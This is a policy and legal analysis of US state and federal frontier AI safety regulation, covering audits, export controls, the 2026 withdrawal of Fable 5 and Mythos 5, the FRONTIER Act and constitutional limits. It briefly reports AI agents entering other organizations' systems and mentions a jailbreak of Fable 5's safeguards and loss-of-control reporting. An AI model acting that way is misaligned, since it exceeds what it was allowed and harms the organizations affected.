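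Michigan's auditor would have to identify any part of a safety protocol that was too unclear to check, which Illinois does not require. The requirement would expose a company that promised only "proportionate" safeguards. Michigan's attorney general could also ask a court to intervene if a developer's activities posed an imminent critical risk. Employees would get much less protection, because the fine for retaliating against a whistleblower could not exceed $500, though the employee could also sue for damages.

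Michigan's House Bill 4668 had bipartisan support but faced gridlock, according to Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025). A committee approved it on 11 September 2025, and the House sent it to another committee a week later. LegiPlex's *Michigan House Bill HB4668* lists no later action.

In Massachusetts, state Senator Barry Finegold, a Democrat, proposed a bill in January 2025 much like California's SB 1047. It would have required a "killswitch" for the riskiest models and their derivatives, according to the Massachusetts Legislature. A later bill, *Senate No. 2630*, dropped that approach and borrowed from California's SB 53, including its title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

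The Senate then moved the subject into a large economic development bill. The Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights* for the draft describes safety frameworks and a commission that would only consider compulsory audits. The version that passed on 23 July 2026 was much tougher. According to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026), independent evaluators would assess each leading developer's frontier models for catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days, and the findings would be public. There would also be a yearly compliance review like Illinois's.

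These evaluators would judge the model itself, independently of its developer's guidelines. A company with a weak framework could pass an audit in Illinois and still receive an alarming public report in Massachusetts, but the state could not use that report to halt development. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026) quotes Finegold as speaking of "ensuring catastrophic risk never occurs" when the bill passed. The bill cannot ensure this because it leaves the release decision to the company.

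Anthropic called the proposal the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared Illinois's audit to a yearly check of a car's brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart every few months. He was criticizing Massachusetts, but his comparison also fairly describes how little an Illinois auditor has to examine. OpenAI also argued that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that defenders need. That would be a serious drawback if a model had to wait for its review, but Ryan describes a recurring evaluation, not a condition of release.

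The House and Governor Maura Healey, who left the AI provisions out of her own proposal, have not yet agreed. According to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026), a committee of six negotiators from both chambers still had the bill in mid-November and has until 5 January 2027 to agree on a text and get it passed.

### Which provisions spread

| | Sponsor | Harm threshold | Main duty | Outside check | Status |
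|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | Edly-Allen (D) | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework | Yearly compliance audit | Signed July 2026 |
| **Illinois SB 3444** | Cunningham (D) | 100 casualties or $1 billion | None; publication earns a liability shield | None | In committee in April 2026 |
| **Utah HB 286** | Fiefia (R) | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion | Publish and follow safety and child protection plans | None | Failed March 2026 |
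| **Michigan HB 4668** | Lightner (R) | More than 100 casualties or $1 billion | Publish and follow a protocol; risk report every 90 days | Yearly compliance audit | Stalled since September 2025 |
| **Massachusetts economic development bill** | Finegold (D) | About 50 casualties or $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework | Risk evaluation every 120 days; yearly compliance review | In negotiation |

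"Casualties" here means deaths and serious injuries.

California's SB 53 changed what other legislators copied. In the first half of 2025, bills in Massachusetts, Michigan and Illinois borrowed from SB 1047 or from drafts that required regular risk reports and audits. After Newsom signed SB 53, its 10^26 threshold, $500 million revenue test and requirement to publish a framework became standard in other states' bills. Utah's bill used all three, though it also added other provisions. None of the bills in the table would ban an unreasonably risky release, require a shutdown switch or make computing providers identify their customers.

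Illinois's SB 315 revived the audits that California and New York had dropped. Representative Daniel Didech had proposed yearly audits in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), more than a year before he became SB 315's chief House sponsor. A legislature that wants to go beyond California can require audits without deciding how much danger is acceptable, which may explain why audits survived when limits on release did not.

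The party that controls a state's government predicts whether these bills become law better than the party that wrote them. Republicans wrote the Utah and Michigan bills, but all three states with laws have Democratic governors and legislatures. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November 2026, and they expect that states may move faster than Congress. Further bills are therefore likely in 2027, though many of the winning candidates had campaigned on data centers and surveillance.

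### Whether one compliance program is enough

Nothing in the California, New York and Illinois laws forces a developer to break one in order to obey another. A developer can write one framework detailed enough for New York, have it audited for Illinois and publish it everywhere. It can meet the 72-hour deadline for every incident report and give all its safety staff an anonymous reporting channel. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as versions of one "core regulatory template".

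A developer must still send the same incident report to several offices, register separately in New York and Illinois, and pay a fee in each. If it breaks one promise in its framework, each of the three states can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, for a total of up to $3 million. The three attorneys general could also interpret undefined phrases such as "expert-level assistance" differently, so the developer would have to plan for the strictest interpretation.

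A future federal rule could make the differences between states harder to manage. California and New York may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of their own. In Illinois, complying with a federal standard could satisfy the state's whole Act, but only if that standard also requires equivalent independent audits. If a federal rule covered reporting without requiring such audits, developers might be able to switch to federal reporting in California and New York but not in Illinois.

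In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call the state laws an "emerging patchwork", and Fowler told Ryan that inconsistency "just means confusion". There is little evidence that the frontier laws enacted so far cost companies much. If New York's fee came to about $1 million a year and Illinois charged the same, the two fees would total 0.4% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. Audits and staff time would cost more, but much of the paperwork is the same in every state. The hundreds of other state AI bills, on subjects such as hiring software and deepfakes, are better evidence of a patchwork, but they show little about how burdensome the weapons rules are.

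The complaint would be stronger if the pending bills became law as written. Michigan's bill would also cover models below the other states' computing threshold and require a risk report every 90 days, while Massachusetts's would require evaluations every 120 days. A developer could still obey all of these rules, but it would need a second way to decide which models are covered and nearly continuous outside reviews.

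## How the federal government handles the same risk

Congress has not passed a law specifically on AI weaponization risk, so federal officials rely on agreements with companies and on powers that Congress granted for other purposes. Most of these tools are less transparent to the public than the state laws. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of them to take two of the most capable models off the market within hours. Officials in California, New York and Illinois have no comparable power.

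### The 2023 reporting rule

The 10^26 threshold in the state laws comes from an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Companies training, or planning to train, a model above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department how they were protecting the training run and the weights, and what their safety tests had found, including any tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons. These reports went to officials and were not made public. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry.

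For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. This lower threshold would have covered some of the small, specialized models that Newsom worried about when he vetoed SB 1047. California, New York and Illinois all left it out of their laws.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The scheme had lasted less than 15 months, and the Commerce Department had never finished a proposed regulation that would have made the reports quarterly.

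### Voluntary testing and the September accord

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests frontier models for the Commerce Department, but only when a developer agrees. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. Outsiders mostly learn about CAISI's work from the companies. For example, Anthropic mentioned CAISI's biological testing in a system card.

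CAISI's staff can test the model itself, which an Illinois auditor has no duty to do. They cannot make the developer change anything.

A broader set of promises followed on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company is to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The controls should cover biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

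Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage* criticized the 308-word text for containing no deadlines or penalties. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies later agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they meet these deadlines, the auditors will start about a year before Illinois requires any. But the auditors will report to the companies' own boards, and companies will face no penalty for missing a deadline.

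### The June 2026 executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic spying agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

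A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the partners use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. The 30-day limit covers only the period before partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. A draft in May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

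Participation is voluntary. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize any compulsory licensing or approval before release. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that a compulsory scheme would have needed a statute, and the order did not invoke one.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, defends the order by saying it standardizes a practice companies already had. OpenAI, for example, had a program that gave trusted defenders access to its models before the public got them. Early access is valuable if a bank or a power company can fix its software before attackers have the same tool.

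The agencies finished the details by the 1 August deadline but did not publish them. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to the framework while the public still did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents and sued. On 30 October the government told the group that all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, were exempt from disclosure. The records included a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One exemption the government claimed for this document normally protects internal deliberations, which fits poorly with terms that outside companies have already accepted. The government also claimed the exemption for classified material, which is harder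 for outsiders to dispute.

Keeping the AI review framework secret favors companies that already know its rules. Open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, and a coalition from both left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that review before release is reasonable but argues that the thresholds need not be secret. For decades, the government published the key lengths that triggered export controls on encryption but kept its assessment methods classified. The same approach would work here, letting developers know whether a model was likely to need review without revealing how the NSA tests it.

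The framework also has little effect on open-weight models. It says that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A source told Axios that the arrangement depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which matters little to a developer in China.

### Powers that Congress granted for other purposes

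**Export controls** apply when a controlled item leaves the country or reaches a foreign person. The Commerce Department can require a license through a public regulation. It can also use an "is informed" letter to notify one company privately that it now needs a license. Commerce has regularly sent such letters about chips bound for China when a customer might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

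Chips are still the main target of AI export controls. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers, Lau and colleagues report. Chip controls can slow a foreign developer, but they don't stop an attacker from opening an account with an American chatbot. A Biden administration rule from January 2025 would also have controlled exports of model weights, but Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

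**Screening of DNA orders** makes a later step in an attack harder. Some companies make DNA to order, and a person trying to reconstruct a virus might buy the pieces from them. Suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the buyer is. A 2024 federal framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that do this. In May 2025, Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

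Screening orders works no matter which AI model the attacker used, including an open-weight model without safeguards. It also adds an obstacle that Active Site's volunteers did not face. But a condition on federal grants does not bind buyers without one. The public can read the screening rules, though not the results for particular orders.

**Procurement** gives the government influence over companies that want to sell to it, because it can write safety terms into a contract or refuse to buy. For example, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 calls for AI systems in national security work to be reliable and controllable. Contract terms bind only the supplier, and the public may never see the terms for classified work.

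The Pentagon has also used procurement to punish a company. In early 2026, after a dispute over a contract for classified systems, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Anthropic and the Pentagon are still in court. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the Commerce Department meanwhile kept its testing agreement with Anthropic.

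**The Federal Trade Commission** (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices and compel companies to hand over documents and testify. On 30 September 2026 it disclosed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to AI Central, the inquiry concerns how the companies contain their AI agents and what they disclose about them, and follows a series of incidents in which agents entered other organizations' systems. The FTC also planned to take testimony from METR, a testing nonprofit that had audited several of the incidents.

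The FTC's power over deceptive claims resembles SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that advertised an unreliable filter as reliable protection against bioweapons could face action under either. It would be much harder to bring a case against a developer that sold the same model but admitted the weakness. The public normally learns what an FTC investigation found only if the agency sues or settles. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described AI companies' safety campaign as a strategy to shut out competitors, so he may be unlikely to advocate stricter safety rules.

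### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. It then released a public version, Fable 5. Within days, researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and a US company took its concerns to senior officials.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

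The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. According to the Atlantic Council, an unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which mostly involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had exposed a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had a stronger case.

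On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Four days later he lifted the license requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. In return, it had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models, and limit Mythos 5 to approved US organizations. The Atlantic Council notes that these terms came from a private negotiation and gave other developers no guidance.

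**The legal basis** was weak in several places. Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the government factual grounds to worry about those services, but it found no precedent for using that worry to require a license for every foreigner in every country.

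The larger difficulty is whether using a chatbot is an export at all. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user gets answers from the model but never sees its weights or source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce concluded that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks it.

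Commerce's best answer is that a foreign laboratory with access to the model could use distillation to reproduce much of what it can do. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing, because the rules already exempt compiled software from this kind of control even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. The argument for applying the controls to Anthropic's foreign employees was stronger, at least for those who handled the weights directly.

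Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June because it had staff in Canada who used Fable 5. Once Commerce lifted the controls, the court may have had little left to decide, so the theory could still be applied to another model.

### The argument that a licensing system now exists

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model to a small group of trusted partners instead. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI described its decision as cooperation, but Anthropic's models were still offline when OpenAI made that decision.

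*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article on the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner had made the full argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the president set the standard a model must meet, choose who gets it early and decide when the public can have it. A company that has watched a competitor lose its main product for 19 days will comply with a government request as if it were an order.

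Conner accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but he worries about how an administration could use that power without supervision. It could secretly give one political party's committee early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while a favored rival released its own. The center is a left-leaning think tank, but his description has support on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concluded that the supposedly voluntary program was an involuntary licensing regime. The free-market James Madison Institute warned that officials who can block a company's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety.

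The term "licensing" fits the biggest American sellers of closed models better than it fits the whole industry. The published order doesn't require developers to submit models, and an open-weight developer abroad can ignore the process. In one respect, the system is also worse for companies than a license, which would at least specify what they had to do to stay in business. Anthropic had worked with the US government for weeks to test Fable's safeguards before launch, and Commerce still ordered the model withdrawn.

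### The FRONTIER Act

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would replace much of this ad hoc approach with a statute. As introduced in July 2026, it would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, whereas the state laws set none.

The bill would also fix some weaknesses in the states' incident rules. A developer would have 72 hours to report stolen weights or a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. Each day of a violation counts separately, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, so a report 90 days late could cost up to $90 million. In exchange, the bill would override most state rules on the same subjects.

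**Licensed verifiers.** Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Very large ones would also have to hire a federally licensed, independent verification organization to judge whether their precautions were good enough. The verifier would report to the company and the government at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to say what it planned to do about any recommended fixes, and the verifier would have another week to comment on the plan. If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

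The verifier would have some protection from commercial pressure. The company would still choose and pay the verifier, but the verifier could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The verifier would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. This immunity should make it easier to find firms willing to do the work, but it would remove one reason for them to be careful.

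The bill defines protection as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is hard to calculate. A model might speed up drug research for millions of people and also slightly raise the chance of a man-made pandemic, and two competent verifiers could disagree completely about whether the benefits outweigh the risk. SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" standard was also vague, but it did not imply that a large enough benefit could justify any level of danger.

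**Emergency orders.** The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process would have two stages:

- A provisional order could last up to 45 days and would need only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there was no time. It could request a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide.
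- A final order would need written findings of fact. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times by making new findings. The developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington.

The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, or as much as $900 million over a 90-day order. A person who broke one willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. An order would normally cover fine-tuned versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by distilling the model. The order would do little about weights that others had already downloaded, because it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them.

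"Imminent" may also cover more than the word suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Under a literal reading, a model that might contribute to an attack several years from now poses an imminent risk, because the risk is already present even though the harm is not. A court would probably look for something more urgent, but Congress could settle the question by defining "imminent" more clearly.

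### The Anthropic case under the bill

Under the bill, a single provisional order could have kept Anthropic's models withdrawn for the full 19 days. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, so the public might have had no official notice of the order until the Secretary rescinded it. The bill also bars courts from reviewing provisional orders before a final order, except on constitutional claims.

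Anthropic would still have been better off under the bill. Commerce would have had to explain the preliminary basis for its order. At a hearing, it would also have had to hand over the information behind the order and show that the evidence was adequate. Congress would have received a copy within three days. If the company was right that the technique exposed only minor flaws, the order would have been hard to justify under the bill's definition of catastrophic risk.

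The bill would make these orders the only way for the executive branch to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent another improvised shutdown. However, Lutnick's letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and a future Secretary could get around this limit by citing the same danger and arguing that the restriction had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

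The bill will expire with the current Congress in January 2027 unless it becomes law. Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats won both chambers in November, so she should have a better chance of getting a vote.

Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain precursor traits, according to a November report in Reason magazine. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Neither proposal has become law.

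### How the states and the federal government compare

| | California, New York and Illinois | Federal practice in 2026 | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public or secret** | Public rules and frameworks; confidential incident reports | Public executive order; secret thresholds and terms | Public rules and final orders; provisional orders may stay unpublished |
| **General rule or case-by-case order** | The same duties for every developer above a threshold | Requests and letters to individual companies | General rules, plus emergency orders to individual companies |
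| **Written duty or discretion** | Written duties, but companies set their own risk limits | Mostly officials' discretion | Written duties and federal minimums; discretion over emergencies |
| **Power to stop a release** | None on grounds of danger | Used once, on a disputed legal basis | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| **Access to intelligence** | Company reports and public evidence | Classified tests and intelligence agencies | Commerce can draw on federal agencies; state attorneys general can opt in to company reports |

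The federal government's advantages matter most in an emergency. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a terrorist group is using an American model to grow a pathogen. A state regulator would probably not know. If it found out, it could call the police but could not order the developer to switch the model off. Federal officials could know within hours and, judging by the June precedent, have the model offline the same evening. They can also warn other governments.

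State law is more useful when the danger comes from officials themselves. New York's attorney general has to identify a duty in the statute and persuade a court that the company broke it. She cannot hold back a company's model because the governor dislikes its chief executive. Rival developers can read the same statute and know what they must do. The federal process currently has none of these protections. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gave the company some reason to suspect that the June order was about more than a jailbreak.

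State laws are also harder to undo. Trump ended the 2023 reporting rule by signing an order, and his successor could end the June 2026 framework the same way. Repealing SB 53 would take a vote of the California legislature. But a legislature can take a year to fix a mistake, and neither California nor New York has yet closed the gap in its rule on stolen weights.

California and New York can pass developers' incident reports to federal agencies, but nothing in the June order lets a state see the NSA's results. New York's regulator could therefore read a company's reassuring summary of its own tests while federal officials hold a classified assessment that contradicts it.

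State and federal rules also cover different dangers. If a model outperformed every virologist but hacked no better than last year's models, the NSA's test would not flag it, judging by the published text of the June order, so there would be no 30-day review unless the secret framework goes further. CAISI might test the model if the developer agreed. The state laws would let the developer release the model once it had published a summary of its own tests and followed its own framework. An equally strong hacking model would face the federal review, but the states' definition of catastrophic risk leaves out any cyberattack that a person supervises.

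## Constitutional and practical limits on the states

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued to block California's SB 53 or New York's final RAISE Act. Predictions about court challenges therefore rest on cases about other subjects, such as pigs, nuclear reactors and social media. Those cases suggest that the First Amendment is the most serious threat to New York's law, because the law makes companies publish their assessments of catastrophic risk. Federal law on weapons and exports leaves the state plenty of room to regulate. The rules on interstate commerce mainly threaten a clause about universities.

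### Preemption

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) describes three ways federal law can displace state law. In express preemption, Congress states in a statute that it is overriding state law. In field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest in it is so dominant, that courts infer there is no room for state law. In conflict preemption, federal law displaces a state law because nobody could obey both, or because the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve.

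The case concerned California's moratorium on new nuclear power plants, which would last until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of radioactive waste. The Court held that the federal government had occupied the whole field of nuclear safety, apart from a few powers it had expressly given to the states. California therefore could not have banned reactors on safety grounds. But Congress had left the states their traditional authority to decide whether they needed new power plants and what electricity should cost. California argued that reactors with nowhere to send their waste might have to shut down, which made them a poor investment. The Court accepted that economic reason and upheld the moratorium.

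New York could not defend the RAISE Act as serving a purpose other than safety, because the Act's findings cite catastrophic risks and section 1421 requires large developers to describe how they handle them. The Act would probably be preempted if Congress had occupied the field of AI safety. But Congress has passed nothing for AI models comparable to the Atomic Energy Act, which gave a federal commission exclusive power to license reactors and nuclear materials.

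A challenger could argue instead that federal control of weapons or exports already covers the subject. The weapons argument is weak because New York has long had its own crime of possessing a biological weapon alongside the federal one, and neither crime deals with how a software company documents its risks. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, not what a developer publishes about its safety practices, which is the subject of section 1421.

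A later U.S. Supreme Court case, *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), also supports a narrow reading of the fields reserved to federal law. A company argued that federal nuclear law overrode Virginia's ban on uranium mining. Six justices disagreed because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's authority begins only after uranium leaves the ground. Three of them added that field preemption depends on what a state did, not why. The other three declined to go that far, so the role of a legislature's motives is still open, according to SCOTUSblog's *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted*. By the same reasoning, federal power over the export of a model doesn't automatically extend to every earlier decision about how to test it.

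Conflict preemption is also unlikely for most of the RAISE Act. In the reactor case, a federal license allowed a utility to build a plant but did not require it to, so the utility could obey both governments. Section 1428 of the Act bars a large developer from operating in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement. If federal officials cleared a model for release, the developer could still wait until it had filed. The Act also would not have required Anthropic to keep selling the models that the Commerce Department ordered it to withdraw in June 2026.

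A challenger might also argue that the Act obstructs a federal goal of leading the world in AI. But the Supreme Court said in 1983 that Congress did not want to promote nuclear power "at all costs", and the lead opinion in the uranium case looked for Congress's purposes only in the text of the statute. A president's policy is an even weaker basis for preemption. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls congressional action or authorization the "critical predicate" for preemption. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, similarly doubts that existing federal rules could displace many state AI laws. That would change if Congress passed an express preemption clause.

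### Interstate commerce

Courts have long inferred that Congress's power over interstate commerce restricts state laws that interfere with it, even when Congress has not acted. This doctrine is called the dormant commerce clause. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for an industry group, quotes the Supreme Court's description of it as a "negative command".

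The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in conditions it considered inhumane, wherever the farm was. Farmers elsewhere objected that California was in effect regulating their farms. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but the justices disagreed about why. The appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina divides dormant Commerce Clause doctrine into three parts: discrimination, regulation outside the state's borders, and undue burdens. He was speaking in *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a discussion hosted by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

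Discrimination against out-of-state businesses is the core of the doctrine, and laws that discriminate rarely survive. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* concludes that none of the significant state AI laws it considered treats in-state and out-of-state economic interests differently. *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, from the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, makes the same point. This is true of how the RAISE Act treats companies, which have the same duties whether they are based in Manhattan or San Francisco.

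Section 1426 exempts academic research only at universities in New York. That preference raises a constitutional problem even though universities are nonprofits. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a Maine tax exemption that favored charities serving mainly Maine residents.

The exemption for universities is probably the Act's clearest defect under the commerce clause, but it may never matter, because few universities can afford to train a frontier model. The Act also has a severability clause, so a court could strike down the exemption and leave the companies' duties in place.

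**Regulation outside the state** is harder to assess. The pork case established that a law isn't invalid merely because it has practical effects elsewhere. Mezzina thinks the result might have been different if California had banned raising pigs inhumanely in Iowa whenever the pork later reached California. That law would have regulated the Iowa farm directly, whereas the actual law regulated a sale in California.

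The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Tying the duties to activity in New York helps the state defend the Act in court, but it excludes a model that a company trains in California and its staff use only there. New York need not receive the summaries of internal risk that the Act would otherwise require for that model. If one employee in the company's Manhattan office used it, the model would arguably be operating partly in New York, and the duties would apply.

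The filing rule in section 1428 is more vulnerable to constitutional challenge. William Jay, another lawyer on the a16z panel, criticized state laws that bar a company from deploying a model anywhere until it has filed paperwork with one state. He said the burden may be small, but the company needs New York's permission to act in a national or even international market. New York's final text forbids deploying a model "in whole or in part in New York state" without a filing. Read broadly, this covers a nationwide release because part of the deployment is in New York, so the whole launch would be unlawful until the company filed. A narrower reading would make only the New York part unlawful.

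Allon Kedem, a third panelist, pointed out that courts often choose the reading that avoids a constitutional problem. Under the narrow reading, a company that objected to the rule could block users in New York and launch everywhere else. Courts have accepted similar solutions. When CNN challenged a California law on captions for online videos, the state answered that CNN could detect Californian visitors and show captions only to them.

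Open-weight developers can't avoid New York's law by blocking users there, because posting the weights counts as deploying the model and the developer can't control where people run the copies. Mezzina expects courts to ask whether a developer directed its conduct toward the state. The best plaintiff to challenge the law would therefore be an open-weight developer with no customers or staff in New York. But the filing rule applies only to large frontier developers, and few of those avoid New York altogether.

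**Undue burdens** on interstate commerce can invalidate even a law that treats everyone alike. Under the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the burden must be "clearly excessive" in relation to the law's local benefits. In *Pike*, Arizona had tried to make a grower pack its cantaloupes inside the state, mainly to improve the reputation of Arizona fruit. Six of the nine justices in the pork case kept the test, though some of the others doubted that judges can weigh money against moral or safety concerns.

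New York's filing rule imposes a small burden, requiring a short form and payment of a share of the regulator's costs. Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, calls the commerce clause argument against laws like the RAISE Act "legally meritless" and notes that the Court in *Pike* distinguished safety laws from the rule it struck down. He was writing about the version the legislature passed, and his argument is stronger for the final Act, which requires less.

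Courts can strike down a state law even if the state calls it a safety measure. Iowa once banned 65-foot trucks that neighboring states allowed, so drivers had to go around the state or move their cargo to smaller vehicles. The Supreme Court struck down the ban after finding no good evidence that these trucks were more dangerous than the 55-foot ones Iowa permitted. A challenger to the RAISE Act could cite Active Site's laboratory trial, in which AI made little difference to beginners, while New York could cite developers' decisions to treat their models as dangerous. That evidence is uncertain, but it should be enough to justify a modest paperwork requirement.

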